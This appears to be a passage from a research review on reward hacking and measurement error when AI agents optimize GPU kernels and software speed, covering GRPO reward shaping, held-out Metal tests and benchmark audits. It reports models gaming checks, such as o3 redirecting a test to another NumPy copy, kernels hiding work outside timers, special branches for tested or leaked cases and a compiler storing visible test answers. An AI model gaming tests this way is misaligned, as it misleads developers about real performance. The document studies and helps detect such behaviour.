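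log₂(speedup) − 0.5 × (standard deviation ÷ mean runtime).

They limit the first term to between −0.5 and 4, so speedups above 16× earn nothing extra. They add a separate score for code features that a small model has learned to associate with fast kernels, such as how the code accesses memory.

The penalty is mild. A kernel whose runtimes vary by 5 percent loses 0.025, the same as if it ran 1.7 percent slower. At 20 percent it loses 0.1, more than enough to cancel the slight advantage that the speedup calculation gives erratic kernels. But the harness runs each kernel only five times, so the estimate of its variation is rough, and a good kernel can lose points because something else disturbed the machine. The penalty also doesn't address hidden work, because a kernel that does most of its work outside the timer can have very steady measured runtimes and lose almost nothing.

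### What a cap on the reward changes

Several of these systems limit the reward for very large speedups. Tehrani and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-5, do this with the function σ, whose value never exceeds 1. A limit should reduce the incentive to produce false speedups, but the reduction is smaller than it looks if the training algorithm then rescales the rewards, as GRPO does.

Suppose a GRPO group has eight kernels. Six tie with the baseline, one has a real speedup of 1.5, and one has a false speedup of 18. The table shows the advantage each kernel would receive if the GRPO formula were applied to the three timing rewards. It leaves out the variation penalty and the score for code features.

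| Reward | False speedup of 18 | Real speedup of 1.5 | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin (no limit) | 2.47 | −0.28 | −0.37 |
| Mahmud and colleagues (logarithm, limit at 16) | 2.45 | 0.01 | −0.41 |
| GPT-5 fine-tuning (σ) | 2.39 | 0.30 | −0.45 |

With no limit, the false speedup raises the group average so much that the real improvement gets a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely. With σ, the real improvement gets a positive advantage. A limit therefore protects real improvements, but the exploit still gets by far the largest advantage in every row.

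If no kernel in the group is a real improvement, the limit makes no difference, because GRPO gives a single kernel that beats seven tied ones the same advantage however large its lead. The same is true of CUDA-L1, which clips unusually high rewards at 1.5 standard deviations but then rescales the rewards within each group.

### What made exploits more or less common

These projects used different models, tasks and definitions of an exploit, so their rates are not directly comparable. METR, for example, counted every solution with extra streams, even if the streams didn't improve its result. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes a more controlled study of thousands of attempts by three leading models in five agent configurations. The study held out some tasks to test whether the gains were real.

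Training may spread an exploit that search alone finds only occasionally. CUDA-L1's training produced 82 kernels that exploited a stream the harness did not monitor, while METR's agent, which searched without training, ended up with 17 solutions that used additional streams. These counts fit that explanation, but the two projects differed in too many other ways to prove it.

The model's ability also matters. Kevin's smaller predecessor exploited the reward when it could rarely earn it legitimately, which suggests that a stronger model has less need to exploit it. But a stronger model can also write more complicated exploits, such as the false object that delayed its own calculation, which required a good knowledge of PyTorch.

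Checks before training probably helped Kevin, whose final average speedup of 1.10 looks far more plausible than CUDA-L1's first result of 18. But such checks covered only exploits the researchers already knew about, and Sakana and the CUDA-L1 team both learned of others from outsiders, who could find them because the code was public. Sakana had released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified, and anyone with a suitable GPU could run them in a different order.

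## Kernels tuned to the tested sizes: the Metal benchmark experiments

The false speedups from the AI CUDA Engineer and CUDA-L1 came from faulty timing or faulty checks. A benchmark can also give misleading results for a correct, properly timed kernel if the kernel is fast only on the tested sizes and settings. In August 2026, Gallego measured how often this happens when language models search for faster kernels without being asked to game the test. Of 53 kernels that were faster on the tested cases, 16 (30 percent) showed no improvement on a case that was not used in the search.

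### The search and the held-out configuration

The experiments use 22 tasks in Metal, Apple's language for programming its GPUs. Ten are scientific calculations, such as simulating heat flow or the motion of stars, and come from a suite that *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) introduced in May. The other 12 form a new suite of cryptographic calculations, Metal-ZK. Many of these are for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it. Models have seen little Metal code for such tasks in training, so they can't just recall a standard solution.

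Each task has a working original kernel, three tested configurations and one held-out configuration. A configuration is a particular size, setting or type of input data. In a fluid simulation, for example, the tested grids are 64, 128 and 256 cells wide, and the held-out grid is 192 cells wide.

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each ran one search per task, and 65 searches finished. In every round, the model saw the task description, the best kernel so far and detailed results for its last attempt, then wrote a new kernel. The harness ran it on the three tested configurations and calculated

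score = (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3),

where each f is the kernel's speed as a fraction of the hardware's limit. A wrong answer on any configuration made the score zero. The new kernel replaced the old one only if its score was higher. Most searches lasted 10 to 15 rounds. Only then did the harness run the final kernel on the held-out configuration, so this result could not influence the search.

The models had information on how the harness calculated the score. Their instructions required kernels to work for any value of the settings, and the prompts did not encourage gaming the score.

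### Why 16 kernels failed

Gallego counts a kernel as a win if it is at least 1.05 times as fast as the original on the tested configurations. A win carries over if the kernel is also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast on the held-out configuration. The table shows why 16 wins did not carry over, with one example of each cause.

| Cause | Kernels | Example | Speedup on tested cases | Speedup on held-out case |
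|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the tested configurations | 9 | Fourier transform (GPT-5.5) | 2.95 | 0.23 |
| Wrong on untested configurations | 2 | Random sampler (Opus) | 10.6 | Wrong answer |
| Overfitted to the statistics of the tests | 3 | Sorting points into buckets (Gemini) | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Harmless | 2 | Wave simulation (Opus) | 1.26 | 1.00 |

The Fourier transform kernel had fast routines for lengths of 32, 64 and 128. For any other length, it used a textbook method in which the amount of arithmetic grows with the square of the length. At the held-out length of 256, this took about 32 times as much arithmetic as the original kernel's method.

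The sampler had separate code for problems with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and used the 32-dimensional version for all other sizes. With 24 dimensions, it processed 32 entries where only 24 existed, and its results were wrong. The other wrong kernel contained a slightly incorrect constant in code that no tested configuration ran.

The bucket kernel contained no special case, but it relied on the points being spread evenly, as they were in the tests. In the held-out data, one bucket received about 38 percent of them. Opus's kernel for simulating magnetic spins shows how the score can encourage overfitting. It was about 4 percent slower than the original on the two larger tested grids. Its overall speedup was still 1.13, so it must have been about 1.57 times as fast on the smallest grid, and the search kept it only because of that gain.

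The wave kernel was harmless because the original already ran at 97 percent of the hardware's limit on the held-out grid, which left almost nothing to gain.

A language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned these causes and had to cite the responsible code each time. A second model graded 21 cases without seeing the first grades. The two agreed on the cause in 15 cases and on whether the kernel was gamed or harmless in 18, so the total of 16 is more reliable than its breakdown by cause.

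### How large the failures were

Most of the failures were mild. Eight kernels were between 3 and 12 percent slower than the original, and four were about as fast. Two others ran at about a third or a quarter of the original speed, and two gave wrong answers.

Some of the mild cases may be measurement noise. In the heat-flow task, neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 improved on the original kernel, so the held-out test in *Metal-Sci* compared the original with itself. It still measured speedups of 0.86 and 0.82, a difference of 14 to 18 percent between identical code. Gallego warns in the paper that held-out results can shift considerably between sessions with the chip's temperature and cache state. Of the seven scientific kernels that failed, only the Fourier transform and the sampler are clearly outside the 14 to 18 percent range.

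The cryptographic results are more reliable. The harness timed each configuration in three repetitions of ten runs. When Gallego repeated the scoring procedure eight times for four kernels, the scores of three varied by less than 1 percent, but the fourth varied by about 10 percent.

The cut-off of 1.05 also hides large losses. Opus's bucket kernel still counts as a success even though its speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18. But many other gains carried over in full. For example, Opus's kernel for adding points on an elliptic curve was 2.70 times as fast on the tested curve and 2.71 times as fast on a different one.

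### The sumcheck kernel

Sumcheck is a procedure for convincing someone that a very long sum is correct without making them add it up. In each round, the kernel receives d tables of numbers and pairs each entry in the first half of a table with one in the second half. It treats each pair as two points on a straight line, at positions 0 and 1, and finds the line's value at every position from 0 to d. At each position, it multiplies the values from corresponding pairs across the d tables, then adds up the products.

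In every tested configuration, d was 2. With d = 2, the kernel needs only the values at positions 0, 1 and 2. If a pair has the values 3 and 5 at positions 0 and 1, the value at position 2 on the same line is 2 × 5 − 3 = 7. With two tables, the kernel needs three multiplications for each pair and its counterpart in the other table, and no loop.

In the fourth round, Opus added a branch for exactly this case and described it as "the benchmark case". Its final kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the original on the tested configurations. The held-out configuration had d = 3 and used a different prime number for its arithmetic, so the kernel used its general branch, which the search had never timed. The answer was correct, but the kernel ran at only 0.90 times the original's speed.

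The instructions prohibited fixing values such as d in advance. Opus's kernel followed the letter of this rule, since it reads d at runtime and then chooses a branch. A stricter prompt would probably not have helped much. When Gallego repeated the search, Opus produced a kernel that had no branch for d = 2 but sped up multiplication only for the tested prime. The new speedups were 5.3 and 0.89.

This loss was avoidable, because GPT-5.5 found a kernel for the same task that was 10.1 times as fast on the tested configurations and 4.28 times as fast on the held-out one. But the search would have selected a narrow kernel over this one if the narrow kernel had scored slightly higher.

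### The carry-less multiplication kernel

Carry-less multiplication is binary multiplication without carrying between digits. For example, 11 × 11 is 1001 in ordinary binary (3 × 3 = 9) but 101 without carries. Encryption software often uses carry-less multiplication, but Apple's GPUs have no instruction for it, so a kernel has to build it from simpler steps.

Opus rewrote the subroutine that multiplies two 64-bit numbers. The new version fills a small table with 16 multiples of one number, then looks up the multiples it needs. The compiler copies this subroutine into the kernel everywhere the kernel calls it. The tested configurations multiply 128-bit values, which results in three copies. On these configurations, the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the original.

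The held-out configuration multiplies 256-bit values and needs 15 copies. Each GPU thread has a small number of registers, the fastest storage on the chip. The 15 copies need more registers than are available, so the kernel keeps moving data to slower memory and back. The kernel's speedup was 0.34, so a job that took the original kernel 100 milliseconds would take about 294 milliseconds.

The code has no suspicious branches for a reviewer to find, and Opus never mentioned the 256-bit case in ten rounds of written reasoning. The two graders identified the same cause but disagreed about whether to call it tuning to the tested configurations or overfitting. Ordinary overfitting seems the better description, since nothing in the code identifies a configuration. The slowdown is the same for the user either way, and only running the kernel under other conditions reveals it.

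### When the prompt reveals the held-out case

In three of the cryptographic tasks, the description accidentally revealed the held-out configuration. One hashing task's description named the SHAKE128 variant, and Gemini wrote a separate fast branch for it. Four kernels with such branches passed the held-out test and are among the 37 wins that carried over, even though Gemini had written those branches specifically for the configuration that was supposed to be hidden.

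To test whether the disclosure caused this, Gallego reran all three models on the three tasks, with and without the revealing details. Four of the nine final kernels written with the details had a special branch for the held-out configuration. All four branches disappeared when the details were removed, but one new branch appeared because GPT-5.5 prepared for several digest lengths, including the held-out 32 bytes. That length is a common standard, and hiding a test case does not help much if a model can guess it.

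The effect on speed is less certain. On a task from lattice cryptography, GPT-5.5's held-out speedup fell from 2.31 with the details to 0.68 without them, and Gallego concludes that the leak had hidden a failure. But on the same task, Gemini's speedup rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus went from a wrong answer to a speedup of 2.29. With only one search per condition, chance could explain any of these changes. Seven of the nine kernels passed with the details, and eight passed without them.

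### A bound on score inflation

Score inflation is the difference between a kernel's average score on the tested configurations and its average over all the configurations that might occur. Gallego proves that, with probability at least 1 − β, it is no more than

r = B × √[((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) ÷ (2N)].

N is the number of tested configurations, B is the range of possible scores, and k is the number of bits of feedback the search receives. If the harness only reports whether each new kernel beats the current best, k equals the number of rounds. For large k, the bound grows as the square root of k/N, so quadrupling the feedback doubles the bound, and quadrupling the number of configurations halves it.

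Feedback matters because it lets the search choose between more kernels. With k yes-or-no answers, a search can follow at most about 2^k paths, and the more kernels it could reach, the better the best of them may look by chance. The logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k, which is why k appears in the formula.

For a search of 10 rounds with one bit of feedback each, three tested configurations and β = 0.05, the expression under the root is (11 × 0.693 + 3.00) ÷ 6 = 1.77, so r is 1.33 × B. That is more than the range of possible scores, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. The real harness reported exact speeds, which could carry up to 1,920 bits in 10 rounds, so the same reduction would take about 67,000 configurations.

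The bound holds for any search strategy, but it assumes that the tested configurations are independent random draws from those that occur in use. Gallego's three configurations were fixed, so the bound is only a guide for these suites. It also covers only errors from the choice of configurations. If a kernel's memory layout suits the test machine at every size, the average over all configurations on that machine includes the same advantage, so the bound does not count it as inflation.

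A second proof shows that the square-root growth is unavoidable if programs can recognise which configuration they are running on. In a simulation with 48 configurations and six yes-or-no answers, a search designed to exploit this gained 14 points on a 100-point scale without any real improvement. Such a search gains little if the test draws its configurations from a very large set of about equally likely values, because a program can't have a branch for each. Unusual values help for the same reason, and the held-out grid widths of 192 and 1,536 exposed kernels with special branches for powers of two.

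### Kernels that do not speed up training

A held-out test can also check whether a faster kernel speeds up the program that uses it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, does this for 43 KernelBench tasks. The agents saw only how fast a kernel ran on its own, and the researchers then measured how fast a complete model trained with it. The study also used ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of hard optimization problems such as scheduling and packing. On these tasks, the agents saw scores for only some of the test cases.

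Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each ran for 100 steps per task, three times in each of five agent configurations. The study counts a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved but the hidden score did not, which happened in 73.8 percent of KernelBench runs and 46.8 percent of ALE-Bench runs. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

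These rates are much higher than Gallego's 30 percent, but the test is also harder to pass. If a kernel accounts for 2 percent of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1 percent, which timing noise can easily hide. Such a kernel would count as reward hacking if training happened to measure slightly slower, even though the kernel is a real improvement. A kernel that fails during training also counts, including one that cannot calculate the gradients training needs, which KernelBench does not test for. A longer search finds more exploits but also keeps more lucky measurements, so the widening gap probably has several causes.

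In four of the five configurations, the agent sometimes stopped to review its own history for signs of reward hacking. On KernelBench, the rate without reviews was 78.5 percent. It fell to 61.5 percent when each step had a 15 percent chance of triggering a review, but was 81.6 percent with a 10 percent chance and 79.9 percent with a 20 percent chance. Nothing obvious explains why only the 15 percent setting would help, so the improvement may be partly luck. Reviewing after every new best score reduced the rate to 59.1 percent on KernelBench but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on ALE-Bench.

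The same team later used hidden tests for correctness instead of speed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to write a C compiler. One version was a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Another looked up stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97 percent of them and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the version with the stored answers.

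Selection by score does not always make reward hacking more common. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applies the workshop study's design to a series of agents that a search had improved on other kinds of tasks. Later agents exploited the kernel tests less often than earlier ones, though the experiment does not show which changes caused this.

### When specialization is good engineering

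Programmers often write special code for common sizes, and it can be worth the effort. *Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) compares kernels compiled for one input size with a general kernel that handles any size. The general kernel was 3.2 to 10.8 percent slower, but compiling separately for four new sizes took 2.5 seconds in total, compared with less than 0.8 seconds for the general version. Specialization therefore saves time overall only if a program uses the same sizes many times.

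Whether a specialized kernel is useful depends on how much of the user's work it speeds up. Suppose a share q of the original program's runtime goes to cases like the held-out one. The new runtime, as a fraction of the old, is

(1 − q) ÷ (speedup on tested cases) + q ÷ (speedup on held-out cases).

For the sumcheck kernel, this stays below 1 until q reaches about 89 percent, so most users who need both cases would still save time. The carry-less multiplication kernel becomes slower overall at about 21 percent, and the Fourier transform at about 16 percent. A developer could avoid these slowdowns by using the new kernel only for the tested cases and keeping the original for the rest. The 8.14-fold speedup is then real, but only for d = 2, and a leaderboard that presents it as a general improvement is misleading.

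Specialized code can also work well on new sizes. *ForgeStencil* (2026) describes a search for kernels that update each cell of a grid from its neighbours. The resulting kernels had separate branches for different grid shapes. On average, they were 4.11 times as fast as the best existing kernels on cubes, which the search had used heavily, and 4.04 times as fast on long or thin grids that it had not targeted.

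Some developers now test kernels on new sizes during the search. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that checks almost every new best kernel on extra sizes and extreme input values. Of the kernels it checked, 95.9 percent passed. One kernel with a speedup of 5.73 failed because its rounding errors grew too large on some of the extra sizes. Fixing the errors reduced the speedup to 4.17, but the search later reached 15.20 by building on the corrected version.

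These extra tests check correctness but not speed, so both the sumcheck and carry-less multiplication kernels would have passed them. The system also reports kernel failures to its agents, which gives the search some feedback about the extra sizes. A developer who wants an unbiased final result still needs to test on a configuration that the search has had no feedback on.

### One chip and one held-out case

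All of Gallego's results come from one laptop chip, Apple's M1 Pro, with a single search for each model and task. Treating the 53 wins as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate of about 20 to 44 percent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the three models worked on the same tasks and the wins are therefore not fully independent. Repeating a search can also change its outcome. In a second run of the carry-less multiplication task, Opus found no improvement.

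Some evidence comes from other hardware, where Lange and colleagues at Sakana tested their CUDA kernels on input sizes that the search had not used. Kernels for two simple tasks lost some of their speed, but those for a more complex task, part of an image-recognition network, did not.

Each task also has only one held-out configuration, so a kernel that passes may still be slow or wrong at another size. Some held-out configurations change several things at once, as the sumcheck test did with d and the prime, so the cause of a failure may be unclear. More held-out sizes would help, as would different input values, which *KernelBench-Verified* uses, but neither can reveal a gain that exists only on the test machine. To check for this, Gallego suggests searching on one Apple chip, such as the M2 Pro, and testing the result on another, such as the M4 Max.

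## Speed benchmarks on real code bases: unstable references and gamed patches

Gallego's suggestion to search on one chip and test on another can also be used to check benchmarks. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published an audit of GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, three benchmarks in which agents speed up real software projects. All three use patches by human experts as their standard, so the researchers measured those patches again on several kinds of machine. Most of GSO's patches and nearly all of SWE-Perf's did not meet their benchmark's own rules in every measurement.

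### Three benchmarks

The tasks come from the history of open-source projects. The agent gets the code as it was before an expert made it faster and writes its own patch. The harness then compares this patch with the expert's, which is called the reference patch.

The benchmarks differ mainly in what they time. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has 102 tasks from ten projects, including the data-analysis library pandas, and times performance tests written by a language model. SWE-Perf has 140 tasks and times unit tests that the projects already had. SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks, each with a script that runs a workload meant to exercise the slow code.

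GSO counts a task as solved if the agent's patch passes the correctness checks and runs at least 95 percent as fast as the expert's. To combine several performance tests, Shetty and colleagues use the harmonic mean,

n ÷ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ),

where each s is the speedup on one test. Suppose a patch makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower. The geometric mean of the two speedups is 10, which looks excellent, but the harmonic mean is 0.2. Agents do write such lopsided patches, so a geometric mean would be easy to game.

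Shetty and colleagues describe the score as independent of the machine because it compares two patches on the same machine, and their tests supported this. But the comparison is only as reliable as the expert's speedup, which may vary between machines.

In the original tests, every model solved fewer than 5 percent of the GSO tasks. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 41 percent.

### Replaying the experts' patches

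Chen and colleagues ran all 740 reference patches on four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors that Google introduced between 2019 and 2025. Each patch ran in three rounds on each type, for 12 replays in total. They checked whether the patch ran faster than the original code in every replay, and whether it also met the rule that had qualified the task for its benchmark.

GSO requires a speedup of at least 1.2 on each selected test, or 1.1 for some tasks with few tests. SWE-Perf requires a statistically supported gain of more than 5 percent. SWE-fficiency requires the average time saved to exceed twice the standard deviation of the new runtimes. The last column of the results table shows the standard deviation across a task's 12 replays, in percentage points, for the median task.

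| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in every replay | Met the rule in every replay | Median change in runtime | Variation between replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% | 3.81 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.41 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% | 2.41 |

Six tasks count as failures because they did not run properly everywhere, for example when a file was missing or a processor lacked an instruction.

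GSO's low count of 39 understates how many of its references are real improvements. Of the 102 patches, 91 were faster every time, although the size of the speedup depended on the machine. A single test that drops to a speedup of 1.19 in one replay disqualifies a task, and Chen and colleagues say this strict requirement may exclude usable tasks.

SWE-Perf has a more serious problem, caused mainly by small gains rather than noise. Its results varied less between replays than those of the other two benchmarks, but even this variation was enough to obscure the gains. The median of 0.03 percent probably understates the real savings somewhat, because SWE-Perf reports only the part of a gain that its statistical test supports. Even so, 101 of the 138 tasks that ran had median gains or losses of less than five percentage points.

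Chen and colleagues suspect that the unit tests are the cause. Developers write most unit tests to check correctness, and such a test may spend little of its running time in the code that the expert improved.

Many of SWE-Perf's reference patches still have some effect. In the audit, 48 of them beat the original code in all 12 independent replays. A patch with no effect would do that only about once in 4,096 tries, so luck cannot explain this result. A favourable memory layout might explain a few of the 48, because the audit varied the machine but not the link order. The rest are probably real improvements that barely show up in the tests.

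### What a reward on such tasks would pay for

Suppose a developer trains an agent on a typical SWE-Perf task and rewards the measured percentage of time saved. Taking the audit's median figures at face value, a patch as good as the expert's saves 0.03 percent, and a single measurement has a standard deviation of 1.41 points. The patch will look faster than the original code 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a patch that does nothing. On a typical GSO task, the expert's gain is 14 times the variation, so a patch that good would almost never look slower.

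The error gets worse when the training algorithm compares several patches. If GRPO samples eight patches that are all as good as the expert's, the luckiest will appear to save about 2 percent, nearly 70 times the real gain, and will get the largest advantage. If the patches' true savings instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, then by Hu and Tang's formula for the winner's curse, only about 1/2,000 of the winner's apparent lead would be real.

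Repeating the measurements is a poor way to reduce this noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 points, a third of the gain, would take about 20,000 replays of every patch, and each SWE-Perf replay already includes 20 repetitions. Some of the 1.41-point standard deviation also comes from differences between machines. Using only one machine would reduce the noise but bias the results toward that machine.

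The reward would still work for a patch that saved 10 percent, which is seven times the variation. But if a test barely runs the slow code, no patch to that code can save that much. A developer can avoid the problem by dropping those tasks or replacing their workloads before training starts.

GSO and SWE-fficiency have much larger gains, but they compare agents with the expert, and agents are catching up. Chen and colleagues examined ten public submissions on the 450 tasks from these two benchmarks that had passed every replay. At least one submission matched or beat the expert on 384 of the tasks, though this number may be slightly too high because the best of ten measurements is more likely to be high by chance. On the other 66, the best patch typically reached 85 to 88 percent of the expert's speedup, and on 27 SWE-fficiency tasks it reached at least 90 percent. Timing errors of a few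 percent matter much more in these close comparisons than when an agent is far behind.

### How one failure can change a ranking

The scoring rule also affects which agent ranks first. GSO gives one point for each solved task and no partial credit. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup on each task by the expert's and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, counting any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001.

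A patch that matches the expert adds 1 to the harmonic mean's denominator, while a patch with a ratio of 0.001 adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and had a ratio of 0.001 on the last would score 498 ÷ (497 + 1,000), or 0.33, instead of 1. The penalty for a failure also depends on the task. SWE-fficiency treats an incorrect patch as if the agent had changed nothing, so the ratio is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. Failing a task adds 2 to the denominator if the expert made the code twice as fast, and 500 if the expert made it 500 times as fast.

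This happened to Claude Opus 4.5, which had a ratio of 0.00134 on one task that accounted for 33.6 percent of the denominator. If the model had matched the expert on that task, its score would have risen from 0.225 to about 0.34. Across the eight submissions that appeared on both leaderboards, the worst ten tasks accounted for 58.5 to 82.8 percent of the denominator.

The table shows how these eight submissions ranked. All used the OpenHands agent software, with different models. For the last column, Chen and colleagues raised the lowest possible ratio to 0.5, so that a failure adds at most 2.

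| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency with capped penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings of eight submissions disagree on the order of nine of the 28 pairs. With the capped penalty, they disagree on only three, so much of the disagreement seems to come from the penalty and not from the tasks. However, scoring SWE-fficiency by GSO's pass/fail rule still leaves six pairs in a different order.

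A heavy penalty can be reasonable, since a company may care more about avoiding one disaster than about making many small gains. But when a developer uses the official score to choose between two versions of an agent, a handful of tasks may determine the choice.

### Patches that game the tests

Even a large, stable speedup can come from a patch that doesn't properly optimize the code. GSO added a check called HackDetector after more and more such patches passed its tests. The check gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a list of criteria. GPT-5 judges the agent's patch several times independently, and the majority verdict is used.

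HackDetector classified about 30 percent of attempts as hacks on average. Some of these failed the correctness tests, but 18 percent of all attempts were hacks that passed. For OpenAI's o3, the figure was as high as 30 percent. Only 1 to 5 percent of attempts were hacks that also reached 95 percent of the expert's speed, so most hacks gained less speed than proper optimization would have.

GSO's strict threshold therefore filters out most hacks, but a reward that rises steadily with speedup would still credit many of them. Hacks that pass the threshold on only a few percent of tasks can also matter, since hacks on 5 percent of the tasks would make up half the score of a model that solves 10 percent. When the developers stopped counting hacks, o3 fell from second to sixth place on the leaderboard, Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth.

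One of o3's patches, meant to speed up the numerical library NumPy, clearly tampered with the test. It made the test load a different copy of NumPy that was already on the machine, so the harness never timed the code that o3 was supposed to improve.

A patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to classify. The task was to speed up selecting rows from a dataset. If the row numbers are consecutive, the program can copy the whole block, which is about 100 times faster than fetching each row. The expert's version checks every number in the list, but Sonnet's checks only the first, middle and last. It therefore treats the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 as consecutive and returns row 3 instead of row 7. The tests contained no list that would expose this error.

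According to *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), METR found in 2025 that o3 hacked 30.4 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

Zhong and colleagues tested three 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 1,968 tasks that agents carry out in a command-line terminal. In 323 of them, or 16 percent, at least one model passed without solving the task. This figure is not comparable with METR's because the researchers told the models to look for shortcuts. It shows how many tasks have a weakness that these models can find, not how often they would exploit one unprompted. Most of the tasks also have nothing to do with speed.

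### Deciding what counts as a hack

GSO's developers concede that it can be surprisingly unclear what counts as reward hacking. Sonnet's patch might be a deliberate gamble on the tests or an ordinary bug, and human programmers write similar patches. The intention hardly matters for the benchmark, because the patch returns wrong rows and a test with a suitable list would reject it.

Using GPT-5 as the judge creates a separate problem, because a majority vote reduces its random errors but not a bias such as a tendency to mistake unusual optimizations for hacks. The developers tuned the criteria by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand, which should reduce false alarms but provides little information about the hacks that GPT-5 missed.

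Zhong and colleagues, who also used a model as a judge, checked by hand the first 49 tasks with at least one reported hack and found no false alarms. With 49 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Their cases were probably also easier to judge, since the models had instructions to cheat. HackDetector's 30 percent is therefore best read as a rough estimate. The drop from 18 percent to 5 percent or less is more convincing, because the same judge produced both figures.

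*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds review by a human performance expert. It tests seven combinations of model and agent software on each of 12 C programs with deliberate inefficiencies. Hidden tests check correctness, and an automatic screen flags suspicious results. The expert then reads the code and the record of what the agent did.

The audit found seven shortcuts among the 84 combinations of agent and task, six by agents using GPT-5.5 and one by an agent using Kimi K2.6. The largest raw speedup was 493, and the largest that passed the checks was about 23. The researchers discarded one apparent speedup of 110 and reran the other six cases with stricter instructions. Only one expert reviewed the results, and only the suspicious ones, so seven in 84 is not a reliable estimate of how often agents take shortcuts. The review would probably have missed a shortcut that added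 20 percent to a genuine speedup.

Cui and colleagues also propose a way to tell shortcuts from legitimate specialization. A gain counts in PERFOPT-Bench only if the same idea still works when equivalent data replaces the test data. Like the held-out configurations for Metal kernels, this experiment avoids the need to judge intent.

Expert review does not show how typical a speedup is. In the main experiment, each agent tried each task once, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 made one data-processing program 23.2 times as fast. In a later pilot on the same task, two fresh attempts by the same agent made it only 1.65 and 2.39 times as fast. The conditions may not have been identical, but the gap is far larger than any plausible timing error. A ranking based on single attempts therefore depends on luck in the agent's search as well as measurement noise.

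### Repeating until the interval is narrow

The harness in *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) determines how many runs are enough as it measures, whereas the usual approach to noise is to choose the number in advance. The benchmark has 102 expert optimizations from three Python libraries, pandas, scikit-learn and xarray, and tests each on several inputs, typically six.

After a warm-up, the harness takes repeated measurements, each the median of several calls. Once it has at least five, it calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for their average. It stops when the interval is no wider than 10 percent of the average, or after 12 measurements or about 30 seconds. Memory use has to meet the same standard. The harness repeats this process in several fresh containers (isolated copies of the software environment) because some variation appears only between launches.

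A change in runtime counts only if

size of the change ÷ widest interval ≥ 2,

with both expressed as percentages. The widest interval is the largest of four, which cover variation within and between containers for the old and new code. If it is 10 percent wide, the harness accepts only changes of at least 20 percent. To accept SWE-Perf's median gain of 0.03 percent, it would need an interval no wider than 0.015 percent. A reward with this filter would pay nothing for most SWE-Perf references, which is better than paying for luck, but it would also miss many real improvements of 5 or 10 percent.

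The intervals are also slightly too narrow. Sarıkayak and colleagues use the value for a normal distribution, 1.64, but the correct value for five measurements is a t value of 2.13. Stopping as soon as the measurements happen to agree also makes the intervals too narrow. Requiring a change to be twice the interval's width is enough to compensate for both problems.

The experts' patches produced a detectable change in runtime on 93.1 percent of the tasks. The agents explored the code for up to 50 steps without seeing the performance tests. Gemini 3.1 Flash wrote a correct patch for 94.1 percent of the tasks, but the harness detected a change in runtime on only 17.6 percent. It detected a change on 14.7 percent for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For most of the correct patches, any measured speedup or slowdown could have been noise. These are not the strongest models of late 2026, and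 newer ones may do better.

All the measurements come from one laptop with an Apple M4 Max chip, and every run uses the same prebuilt software. The fresh containers vary some of the conditions, but a speed advantage from the order of the compiled code would persist in every container. A replay like that of Chen and colleagues would still be needed to show that a gain holds beyond this setup.

### Speed fixes outside benchmarks

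Agents also propose speed improvements to real projects, outside any benchmark that would time them. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 such fixes by six agents, including GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, up to October 2025. Only 11 percent included a performance test or benchmark. The share that reported a measurement ranged from 15 to 20 percent, depending on how many files the fix changed.

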